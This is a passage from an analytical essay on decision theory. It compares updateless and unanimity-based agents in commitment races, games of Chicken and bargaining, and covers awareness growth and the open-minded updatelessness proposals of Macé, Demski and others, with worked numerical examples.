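An updateless agent refuses if its prior has $r = 0.95$ and yields if its prior has $r = 0.8$. In the second case it yields to everyone, including the 80% of opponents it could have deterred. Being updateless allows an agent to refuse opponents who commit first, but whether it does depends on its prior. If it expects to meet enough opponents it can't deter, it will plan to yield.

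Suppose an agent has two models, the first with $r = 0.5$ and the second with $r = 0.99$. Refusing is worse than yielding by 4.5 in the first model and better by 0.89 in the second, so the policies are incomparable. A worst-case fallback yields, because refusing has a worst case of −4.5. An updateless agent that averages the two models refuses only if it gives the second a weight above about 0.83.

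Partial refusal can change these results. Suppose a clash would cost responsive opponents so much that a 5% chance of refusal is enough to deter them. A policy of refusing 5% of the time is then worth

$$r - 0.05 \times 10\,(1-r) = 1.5r - 0.5,$$

which is 0.25 when $r$ is 0.5 and 0.985 when $r$ is 0.99. Both models now prefer it to yielding and to refusing every time, so ex ante unanimity selects it, and so does an updateless agent with any weighting of the two. The conflict between the models was partly a result of giving the agent only two crude options. For partial refusal to work, though, opponents must be able to verify that the agent really will refuse one time in twenty, and the agent must know roughly what a clash would cost them.

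As with the hard demand in the market game, an agent with many models will carry out its refusals only if it adds resolute choice or binds itself some other way. With only step-level unanimity or Dynamic Strong Maximality, it earns 0 from every opponent, even if $r$ is 0.99 in all its models, because responsive opponents foresee that it will yield.

Derek Parfit discussed the same predicament in 1984. In his example, a man with a bomb on a desert island enslaves you by threatening to blow you both up. Parfit argues that it would be rational to turn yourself into someone who visibly ignores threats, because the man would then gain nothing by threatening you. If you do this but he forgets and threatens you over a coconut, you ignore him and you both die. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. An updateless theorist has to say that the refusal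 was also rational and that you were unlucky.

### Opponents who commit without looking

If the agent in this game could tell its opponents apart, it would do even better by refusing responsive ones and yielding to committed ones. That policy is worth $r$, which is more than either simple policy when there are opponents of both kinds, and both rules would choose it. But opponents would then gain by committing before they learned anything about the agent, because it would yield to them.

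The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ran into this trouble. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It tried to show that capable agents don't need to rush. An agent only has to finish its own commitment before it looks at anyone else's, and it can take as long as it likes if it can avoid looking. Both sides will then commit without knowing what the other has done, so each should choose a demand that is probably compatible with the other's, such as about half of a pie.

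If the demands overlap slightly, the post proposes a measured punishment. Suppose both sides demand 51%. Each allows the other to keep at most the remaining 49%, and then destroys a further half a point of the other's pie for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each side ends up with $x$, then

$$x = 49 - 0.5\,(51 - x), \qquad \text{so } x = 47.$$

The overlap leaves each side 3 points below an even split, and larger overlaps lead to much larger losses. If both sides demand $d$ per cent and apply the same rule, each ends up with $200 - 3d$ per cent, so demands of 60% leave them with 20% each, and demands of two thirds or more leave them with nothing. The scheme keeps losses from small misjudgements small, but it doesn't prevent large losses when the two agents' ideas of a fair share are far apart.

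The post's argument may have a fatal flaw, which its author found later. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent who committed without knowing about the exception. Adding it seems harmless, because such an opponent can't have committed in order to exploit it. But if agents include the exception, committing blindly to a harsh demand may be a winning strategy after all, and the race to commit first could start again.

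A commenter on the post gave the best answer to this. Refusing an opponent who has become as unresponsive as a rock is meant to deter the earlier decision to become one. If most of the rocks an agent meets were once calculating agents hiding their origins, the agent should suspect all rocks and refuse them. In the invented game, many of the apparently committed opponents would then be responsive at an earlier stage, so the true value of $r$ would be higher than it looks. The answer works only if those opponents could foresee the agent's refusal while they were still deciding, and the agent's models may disagree about whether they could.

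### A default that opponents know about

Under the default version, an agent with models of 0.5 and 0.99 follows its default. An opponent who knows the default can therefore predict what the agent will do without knowing how plausible the agent finds either model.

If the agent yields by default, opponents have a good reason to make demands, and some who learn of the default may bind themselves to demands in advance. Suppose 95% of opponents would have been responsive, so that refusing was really worth 0.45. If another 5% bind themselves because they hear that the agent yields, the responsive share falls to 90% and refusing is worth −0.1, so the agent's habit of yielding has made yielding the right choice. The agent would also find it hard to reverse course, because a change of policy won't deter opponents who have already bound themselves.

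A default of refusing avoids this but risks conflict. The agent abandons that default only if $r$ is below 10/11 in every model. If $r$ is 0.5 in one model and 0.99 in another, the agent keeps refusing. If the first model is right, it then loses an average of 4.5 per encounter compared with yielding. Two agents that refuse by default are also likely to clash if their demands are incompatible.

An opponent might also exploit the default version by influencing which models the agent considers plausible. This is an inference from the rule, and neither Kokotajlo nor the replies described here make it. Suppose an agent has models with $r = 0.95$ and $r = 0.99$ and a default of yielding. Refusing is better in both, so it refuses. An opponent then persuades it that a model with $r = 0.8$ is also plausible. Refusing is worth −1.2 in that model, which breaks unanimity, so the agent goes back to yielding.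 The opponent only has to show that the agent can't reasonably leave out the new model, not that the model is likely.

An updateless agent that averages its models is harder to influence in this way. If it gives the original two models equal weight, their average is 0.97, and the new model changes its policy only if it gets more than about 36% of the total weight. A more extreme model, in which every opponent has committed, would need only about 6%, and less if the stakes were higher. Both rules can be influenced like this, but under unanimity a single admitted model is enough.

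Manipulation can also make an agent refuse when it would otherwise yield. Suppose an agent refuses by default, but yielding is better under both of its models, 0.5 and 0.8, so it would yield. A rival who would profit from a fight between the agent and someone else could stop it from yielding by making a model of 0.99 seem plausible.

All of these tricks require the opponent to act before the agent settles on its models, or else to raise a possibility that none of those models contains. If the agent has fixed its models and policy and keeps to them, later persuasion is just another observation, and the policy can include a response to it.

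### When both sides expect the other to give way

Two updateless agents can also harm each other even when neither is trying to exploit a known weakness. DiGiovanni grants that updateless reasoning could prevent commitments that are foolish because an agent overlooked something, such as another reasonable standard of fairness. But if both agents refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and they need not have the same prior.

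Let $p$ be an agent's probability that the other will swerve. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, going straight has an expected payoff of $105p - 100$ and swerving has an expected payoff of $p - 1$, so going straight is better if $p$ exceeds about 0.952. If both agents have $p = 0.98$, both go straight and each loses 100, although each expected to gain 2.9.

They wouldn't have accepted a fair coin toss beforehand either, since that is worth only 2 to each. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) makes the general point that if both players expect to go straight while the other swerves, neither will think an ordinary agreement beneficial. With $p = 0.96$, going straight is worth 0.8, so both would still have gone straight without an agreement but would have accepted the coin toss. Talking beforehand therefore helps moderately overconfident agents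 but not the most overconfident ones.

Agents with many models can clash for additional reasons. Suppose each has models with $p$ at 0.9 and 0.98. Going straight is 5.4 worse than swerving in the first model and 2.92 better in the second, so unanimity does not settle the choice. Two agents with the same models then get quite different results depending on their defaults.

| Defaults | Payoffs |
|---|---|
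| Both swerve | 0 each |
| One goes straight and the other swerves | 5 and −1 |
| Both go straight | −100 each |

If both use the permissive version and choose by tossing separate coins, they crash a quarter of the time. Agents with different models may crash even without relying on a default. If $p$ is above 0.952 in every model either agent has, unanimity makes both go straight, even if they have no model in common. A pessimistic model would change an agent's choice only if its default was to swerve, and an opponent who commits first benefits from facing such an agent.

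DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that sufficiently intelligent agents would all reason alike and so avoid these collisions. Agents may have to bargain before they become very capable. Two agents with the same decision theory may still model a problem differently or give weight to different evidence about each other. How well a bargaining method works depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. Agents can also follow the same theory, each doing what is best by its own prior, and have different priors.

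Another proposal was that agents keep the commitments they would have made before they knew who they were or what they valued. Behind this veil of ignorance, they would supposedly not want to start destructive races. A commenter replied that there might be five equally natural ways to set up the veil, each slightly better for some agents than for others. An agent could then commit early to accepting only the version that favors it, which would start a race over the choice of veil.

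DiGiovanni also examines a procedure by Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about fairness. Each agent first offers the outcome it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent, such as payoffs of (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Unless their views are very far apart, they agree on an outcome better than the worst one, and neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

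However, an agent may refuse to take part if it doesn't mind a fight very much and is confident that the other side will back down. It may worry that joining the procedure would embolden the other side to demand more, since the worst conflict would be ruled out. The other side could promise not to demand more than it would have without the procedure, but checking that promise would require knowing what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

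### Commitments that bind after a delay

Some commitments clash only because the parties learn of each other's commitments too late. One proposed protocol addresses these clashes by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period. It needs a shared record of when each commitment was made, kept on a blockchain or by an international body, for example. Its main rules are as follows.

1. A commitment becomes binding only after the period ends, and until then its maker can withdraw it.
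2. Before the deadline, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment, so the maker has a reason to keep it secret.
3. The decision may depend on what happens to another commitment, but only if that other commitment has an earlier deadline.

Suppose the period is one minute. Alice commits to driving straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has heard about Alice's commitment. Without the protocol, they would crash. The protocol lets Bob submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice can't make her decision depend on Bob's, because her deadline comes first. She keeps her commitment and Bob withdraws his, so they don't crash.

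Under a further rule, Bob can let Alice condition her decision on a new offer from him. In the proposal's example, Bob loses 20 by swerving and Alice gains 10 by winning. Bob offers that if Alice stops, he will stop too, concede that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. Alice gets 11 and Bob loses only 1, so both prefer this to the result of their hasty commitments.

The protocol preserves the first mover's advantage, since Alice still wins. It is meant to stop two nearly simultaneous commitments from destroying both sides. It also depends on nearly everyone using the register, and a commenter objected that a first mover would rather make an irrevocable commitment elsewhere. Defenders answered that Alice loses little by using the register, because her decision becomes final before Bob's. But Bob might keep his commitment anyway, hoping to frighten Alice or build a reputation for ruthlessness.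 He could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing his decision and paying a trusted agent to submit it.

The protocol suits some agents better than others. Once Alice's commitment is final, withdrawing is better for Bob in every model, so he will withdraw if he uses step-level unanimity. But an updateless agent may have adopted a policy of ignoring earlier commitments so that nobody would gain by making them, and it will withdraw only if its prior favours doing so. If two agents clash because of their initial priors or defaults, there may be no moment of commitment for the register to record.

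Safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the damage without relying on what either side believes. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, the players make a joint, binding commitment before the game to replace it with one that has the same strategic structure but in which every outcome is better for both of them than the corresponding original outcome. In one replacement for a version of Chicken, if both players choose the move that stands for going straight, they randomise between a real crash and both swerving.

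Since each outcome improves, the agreement is worth more than the original game under any probabilities for the players' behavior, provided they play the new game as they would have played the old one. An updateless agent would accept it whatever its prior, and so would an agent that requires unanimity, even if its default was to sign nothing. The two sides don't need to share a prior, a set of models or an idea of fairness, but they need to reach the agreement before either makes a commitment that rules it out. A player who commits first can still win the milder game that replaces the original.

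## What happens when a possibility turns up that no model contained?

An agent that fixes its policy in advance can include an instruction for every observation it thinks possible, but not for something it has never thought of. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to decide whether its old policy still binds it. Neither rule settles this as it stands, because both rank policies using probabilities that leave out the new possibility.

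### Learning a fact and becoming aware of a possibility

Philosophers call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth." Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their example is a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it never occurs to her that the moth might eat native plants instead. They add that an agent may well foresee that its awareness will grow, but not what it will become aware of.

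Ordinary learning works differently, as an example in Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* shows. Suppose you think your friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, Bayes' rule gives you 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Now suppose you learn nothing about Jan but come across the concept of a leftist, which you had never considered. Bayes' rule can't give you a probability that Jan is one, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that already have some, and your original three added up to 1.

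The best-known proposal for such cases is reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. Liberal, centrist and conservative would stay in the proportions 3 to 2 to 7, but the rule doesn't determine how much probability to move from them to "leftist". Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. Suppose you give liberal, centrist and conservative a third each, and then discover that there are two quite different kinds of liberal. Pettigrew thinks you might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative" instead of equally likely.

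Pettigrew also takes six arguments for updating on new evidence by Bayes' rule and applies them to awareness growth. Some of them then place no constraint on the new probabilities, while others place implausibly strict ones. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence. This is awkward for a decision rule whose choices depend on the new probabilities.

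### Alice and the crazy predictor

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) make the main attempt to extend updateless policy selection to these cases in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They fear that commitment races could push early AI systems to adopt an updateless policy before those systems have thought of everything relevant.

The example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that knows her policy. The predictor dares or swerves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. A normal predictor dares if it expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if it expects her to dare. Alice gets −10 if both dare and crash, −1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares while it swerves. Against a normal predictor, a policy of always daring is therefore worth 0, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1.

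There may also be crazy predictors, which dare whatever Alice's policy is. If $c$ is the prior probability of meeting one, then

$$V_c(\text{always dare}) = -10c, \qquad V_c(\text{swerve if it dares}) = -1,$$

so daring is better if $c$ is below 1/10. The predictor needn't be mad to count as crazy. It may have dared by mistake, or it may have committed itself on the basis of an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across.

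So far this is an ordinary problem for an updateless agent. Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. The predictor dares, and she then considers for the first time that some predictors might always dare. Macé and colleagues represent the situation with two game trees, one for the full game and one for the smaller game Alice had in mind. They borrow this device from the theory of games with unawareness, which replaces a single game with a partially ordered set of games (Schipper, 2011, *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*).

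Alice could ignore the new possibility and dare as planned. Macé and colleagues call this being closed-minded. It keeps her consistent over time, but it looks foolish if her prior left out something important. It may also be impossible, since she might discover a rule that forbids the move she planned.

An open-minded agent instead rebuilds its prior. It assigns crazy predictors the probability it should have given them before the game began, had it thought of them. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then follows the one that is best under that prior. Macé and colleagues call this version ex ante optimal. A second version, which they call unexploitable, does the same unless changing policy would let an opponent profit from the agent's new awareness, in which case it keeps the old policy.

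The table shows what each kind of agent does after seeing the predictor dare. Macé and colleagues offer $c = 0.5$ as a simple illustration. Alice would get this value by treating the two kinds of predictor as equally likely.

| Agent | $c = 0.05$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the predictor's move | Swerves | Swerves |
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded, ex ante optimal | Dares | Swerves |
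| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dares | Dares |

The column for 0.05 shows how open-mindedness differs from ordinary updating. An agent that updates on the predictor's move compares −1 with −10 and swerves. The open-minded agent ignores the move and considers only how common crazy predictors seemed from the start. At 0.05, the policy of daring is worth −0.5, so the agent dares, even though a crash is now certain.

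At 0.5, daring is worth −5 and the ex ante optimal agent swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this and dare. Alice then thinks of crazy predictors, swerves, and gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always be both optimal by its rebuilt prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality, because anyone who endorses the rebuilt prior must also accept the losses that come with the best policy under it.

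Alice gets 1 less by swerving than by daring when she meets a normal predictor, and 9 more when she meets a crazy one. Swerving therefore has the higher expected payoff if $9c > 1 - c$, which is again $c > 1/10$. This threshold already includes her losses to normal predictors that exploit her.

An open-minded agent might still want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if rebuilding its prior takes too much computation, it might come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others would treat it differently once it was closed-minded. The last reason matters most for commitment races. Other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

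### Demski's defence

Abram Demski, whose earlier method had an updateless agent choose its policy after reasoning briefly, took up the idea a year later in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The essay argues that updateless agents have a problem with learning even when they think of no new possibilities.

In a variation on counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for \$100 and you pay. It then asks again every week, for ever, based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you \$10,000 each week. Under the prior, the case for paying is as strong in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for having given up so much money to benefit a world that never existed.

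Several readers were happy to keep paying, and Demski came to think a second example was more persuasive. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance to finding yourself in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You are on Earth, facing Omega. In advance, a policy of paying Omega is worth \$4,950 on Earth, so you should refuse if the lizards' reward for refusing is larger. If Lizard World had only a 1% chance, the reward would have to exceed about \$490,000. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior contains many such odd possibilities, and an updateless agent never stops taking them into account.

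Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning. At time $t$, the agent updates its prior on only its first $f(t)$ observations and chooses the best policy under the result, where $f(t)$ lags behind $t$ but grows without limit. The agent is then updateless about recent observations but has updated on old ones, so it eventually stops paying Omega for the old coin toss. Demski doesn't endorse the requirement as a norm of rationality, and it would weaken the agent's commitments. An opponent irrevocably committed to a demand could win by waiting until the agent had updated on that commitment.

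The essay's main argument concerns uncertainty about which prior is correct. We might build an updateless AI system that should use the human prior when we have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the system will be able to work out which is right, we would want it to do so and then act on the answer. Demski thinks we are in the same position as that system, still working out which prior to use, and should therefore revise our prior as we learn more about what it ought to be.

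One reader answered that ordinary updateless theory can already do this. In their example, one envelope holds \$100, opening the other loses \$10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. The best policy to choose in advance is to run the computation and open the envelope with the \$100. Demski accepted this for well-behaved hypotheses, but pointed to others, called nosy neighbours, that also assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false.

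Suppose a system gives equal probability to two hypotheses about what is valuable. If rainbows are valuable, filling the world with them is worth 100, and if puppies are valuable, filling the world with them is worth 90. The system will be able to see which hypothesis is true.

| Policy | Expected value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Expected value if each counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
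| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |

The system does best by learning when its hypotheses are ordinary. With nosy-neighbour hypotheses, it does best to make rainbows everywhere, even after finding out that puppies are what matters. The reader complained that this is an odd sort of hypothesis, and Demski partly agreed. The essay's objection is that a broad prior contains a good deal of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

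In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, another reader doubted that the problem was special to updateless theory, since an updating agent could also obey an imaginary god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that updateless agents face both this problem and the lizards, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. This seems right, because an updating agent can at least dismiss Lizard World once it sees that it's on Earth. Another objection was that anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward, might cancel them out. Demski admitted overstating the danger but saw no reason to expect everything to cancel.

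A co-author of the 2023 proposal added that they had always meant the agent to revise its prior in two ways, by becoming aware of new possibilities and by reflecting on how one ought to set priors. Later usage is even broader. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the idea as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence, but does not specify which changes.

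### Can an opponent choose what the agent thinks of?

Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races in 2019, objected that open-minded agents would still race, but to commit to strange behaviour. If agents rebuild their priors whenever a new possibility occurs to them, each can influence the others by doing something they had never imagined. A threat that would fail against a closed-minded agent succeeds against an open-minded one, because the threat itself makes the agent aware of opponents who would make it.

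The authors replied that such an agent is no worse off than one that had known about everything from the start. A fully aware Alice with the same prior would also have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her too. Rebuilding the prior therefore gives others an incentive only to tell her things she would have wanted to know when she made her plan. Kokotajlo granted that a rebuilt prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary updated beliefs, since an act the agent already thought possible doesn't change the prior, but wanted to see how much of the problem this solved.

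The reply only works if Alice can work out what she would have thought before seeing the evidence. Suppose that, on calm reflection, she would have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.05. Now that one has apparently dared in front of her, she may settle on 0.15 without noticing that the sight has affected her judgement. She then swerves because of the evidence she meant to set aside.

Her result may also depend on how she divides up the possibilities. If she treats "normal" and "crazy" predictors as equally likely, crazy predictors get probability 0.5 and she swerves. If she first distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor and gives all eleven kinds the same probability, crazy predictors get 1/11, just below the threshold, and she dares. An opponent who influences which distinctions she thinks of can therefore choose the outcome. Macé and colleagues mention equal probabilities only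 as a simple example and leave the right method open, but Pettigrew's results suggest there may be no single right method.

Kokotajlo also questioned the line between awareness growth and updating and, like Soto, doubted that what an agent observes is distinct from what it works out by thinking. Kokotajlo expected races to continue over what agents work out by thinking. The authors agreed that nobody knows how to assign prior probabilities to mathematical facts, but considered this a problem for every theory that needs such priors.

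Steele and Stefánsson's definition makes it harder to say when a commitment may be reopened. They deliberately count absent-mindedness as unawareness, so a driver who briefly forgot that some people never swerve would undergo awareness growth when reminded. That suits their study of decisions, but it would be too generous a test for reopening a commitment, because an agent could reconsider any plan by saying it had forgotten some drawback.

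Another reader thought the apparatus was unnecessary, because in ordinary Chicken being able to revoke a commitment only weakens it, and an agent that suspects its model is incomplete can allow for this in its present probabilities. The authors agreed that Alice should reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong, and that doing so might stop her from committing rashly. If she gave the catch-all 15% and expected that, if it were true, her opponent would dare regardless, she would plan from the start to swerve. But the catch-all doesn't determine what she should do if she thinks of a specific new possibility after committing.

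### Adding a model to the set

For an agent that uses ex ante unanimity, a new possibility may simply mean a new model. Let $P$ be its old set, and let $P' = P \cup \{r\}$ be the set with the new model $r$ added. Suppose that policy $\pi$ is unanimously better than $\pi'$ in the larger set:

$$V_p(\pi) > V_p(\pi') \ \text{ for every } p \in P'.$$

Every member of $P$ is also a member of $P'$, so the same inequality holds for every $p \in P$. The agent therefore already had any preference that it has after adding the model. Adding a model can remove unanimous preferences but can't create or reverse any, and the permissive version never permits fewer policies than before. By contrast, an updateless agent that adds a model to its average can reverse its ranking of policies.

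The proof assumes that the agent keeps its old models unchanged. If the discovery discredits them, the agent may drop or revise them, and new unanimous preferences can then appear. The proof also requires the set of available policies to stay the same, because a newly discovered policy might beat one that the agent was permitted to follow before.

In the market game, $q$ is the probability that the other firm has already committed to a hard demand. An agent whose models set $q$ at 0.02 and 0.1 commits. Before it meets the other firm, it learns that firms in this market often sign contracts with their investors that forbid them to lower a demand. It had never thought of such contracts, and a model with $q = 0.5$ now also seems plausible.

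| Model | Value of committing | Value of waiting | Advantage of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.02$ | 2.74 | 0.98 | 1.76 |
| $q = 0.1$ | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $q = 0.5$ (new) | −3.50 | 0.50 | −4.00 |

Committing is still better under the first two models, but waiting is much better under the third, so the two policies are now incomparable. If the agent can still withdraw without penalty, the permissive version allows either policy.

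### Which default applies after a commitment?

The default version gives a definite answer only once someone specifies the default. Suppose the agent's default was originally to wait, and it committed because committing was better than waiting under both of its models. A new model now favours waiting. If waiting is still the default, the agent needs unanimity to depart from it and no longer has it, so the new model is enough to undo the commitment. If the commitment has become the default, the agent needs unanimity to withdraw, which it lacks because the two old models still favour committing. It then stays committed however large a loss the new model predicts, unless it gives up both old models or revises them until they favour waiting too.

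Bewley's idea of inertia supports the second reading if the status quo is whatever the agent is already doing. This has some merit where changing course causes losses, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on the order in which it thought of the models. An agent that thought of the third model last stays committed, while one that had all three from the start would have waited, even though both now have the same models and payoffs. Restoring the original default removes this difference. It is also closer to what Macé and colleagues recommend, since the agent then does what it would have done at the outset with its present models.

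The default that protects a commitment and the unexploitable version both make it hard for an opponent to get an agent to abandon its commitment by giving it something new to think about. They differ when the new consideration is decisive. If every model of a more aware Alice gave crazy predictors a probability above 1/10, unanimity would make her swerve even if her default was to dare, while the unexploitable version would still have her dare.

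Restoring the original default corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose an agent whose default is to wait has two models, which put $q$ at 0.2 and 0.4 and both favour waiting. It then realises that $q$ might be as low as 0.05. If 0.05 is right, the agent should commit, but it would need unanimity to do so, and adding a model can't create that. Each new model either leaves the agent where it is or sends it back to its default, and considering more possibilities makes a bad default harder to leave.

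### Options that nobody foresaw

An agent may also discover new options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies cases where the agent thinks a choice leads to a final outcome, but on arriving finds that it has another choice to make. These problems do not involve chance.

If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent could already have chosen, Dynamic Strong Maximality still permits every outcome that it permitted at the start and that the agent can still reach. The agent may pick freely among them.

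New outcomes make more difference. Petersen extends the rule by treating the old and newly discovered choices as a single problem, so that the agent never takes an option if it knew earlier that it could have had a better one. Suppose the agent chose B, worth (3, 3) under its two models, over A, worth (4, 1), and expected no further choices. If it then finds that it can swap B for A⁻, it must keep B, just as it must in the money pump that it could foresee.

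As long as its preferences are transitive, the agent then won't end up with an outcome that is beaten in the enlarged problem if it could still have reached one that isn't. But it may regret its first choice. If it took A and then learned that B would have given it access to A⁺, worth (4.1, 1.1), it would have missed something better in both models. Petersen attributes this loss to the agent's ignorance rather than its incomplete preferences, because an agent indifferent between A and B could have made the same choice.

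An agent that must keep B when it could have A⁻ behaves as if it preferred B, which is the effect that worried Wentworth. Petersen shows that this effect is limited. Suppose outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but no two from different groups. For example, it might rank flats within one city by price but be unable to compare flats in different cities. However many unforeseen choices it meets, it may still choose freely between the best outcomes of different groups. With five cities, its behaviour leaves at least five outcomes unranked against each other.

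Unanimity over models often doesn't sort outcomes into such groups. Getting nothing, worth (0, 0), is worse than both A and B in both models. The agent can therefore compare nothing with either A or B, but can't compare A with B, so the three outcomes can't be grouped this way. A narrower result of Petersen's still applies, so the agent can choose freely among outcomes that are incomparable with each other, provided that no outcome, including those it hasn't thought of yet, beats any of them.

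These results concern new options, not new models. Adding a model makes Petersen's rule ambiguous. Its second condition excludes any plan that another plan beat in every model at an earlier choice, and "every model" could mean the models the agent had then or the ones it has now. When the agent in the market game first chose, committing beat waiting in both of its models. If that result still counts, the agent may not withdraw, even though its present models permit it. If the agent repeats the comparison with the new model included, committing no longer beats waiting in every model, so the agent may wait. Petersen's proofs use a single probability distribution, so this ambiguity doesn't arise in them. Choosing between the two readings is much like choosing between the two defaults.

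### Correcting a mistake and staying credible

How easily the market agent can undo its commitment depends on both the rule and the version of it.

| Agent committed on models of 0.02 and 0.1 | What the model with $q = 0.5$ must do to reverse the commitment |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, original default of waiting restored | Seem plausible enough to include |
| Open-minded updateless, old models weighted equally | Get more than about 24% of the weight |
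| Unanimity, commitment as the default | Displace or change both old models |
| Closed-minded updateless | Nothing can reverse it |

The 24% comes from averaging the models. The old models average 0.06, and adding the new one with weight $w$ raises this to $0.06 + 0.44w$, which reaches the threshold of 1/6 when $w$ is about 0.24. Unlike the unanimous agent in the top row, the open-minded updateless agent can also correct the opposite mistake. If it had been waiting because its equally weighted models gave 0.2 and 0.4, it would commit once a new model of 0.05 had more than about 53% of the weight.

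So unanimity corrects a hasty commitment more easily if the agent goes back to a default of waiting, but open-minded updatelessness is more flexible overall. However, others can exploit a commitment that is easy to correct. If a firm knows that one plausible model with $q$ above 1/6 will make the agent withdraw, it can refuse the demand and look for an argument for such a model.

Suppose that any firm can find such an argument and that the agent then does no worse than if it had waited. If the model of 0.1 is right, openness lowers the agent's average payoff per encounter by 0.8, from 1.70 to 0.90. If the model of 0.5 is right, openness raises it by 4. Being this open is therefore better on average if there is more than a one in six chance that the new model is right and the old one wrong. An updateless agent can make this calculation with its rebuilt prior, but an agent that won't assign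 weights to its models can't, and has to decide how open to be when it chooses its default.

An agent might try to get both benefits by considering the possibilities it thinks of itself but ignoring those an opponent brings up. That would defeat a firm that invents reasons to withdraw, but the agent would also ignore true warnings from opponents who have bound themselves. In the game of Macé and colleagues, Alice learns that crazy predictors might exist when she sees a predictor dare, and she can't tell a normal predictor that is exploiting her from a crazy one that will crash.
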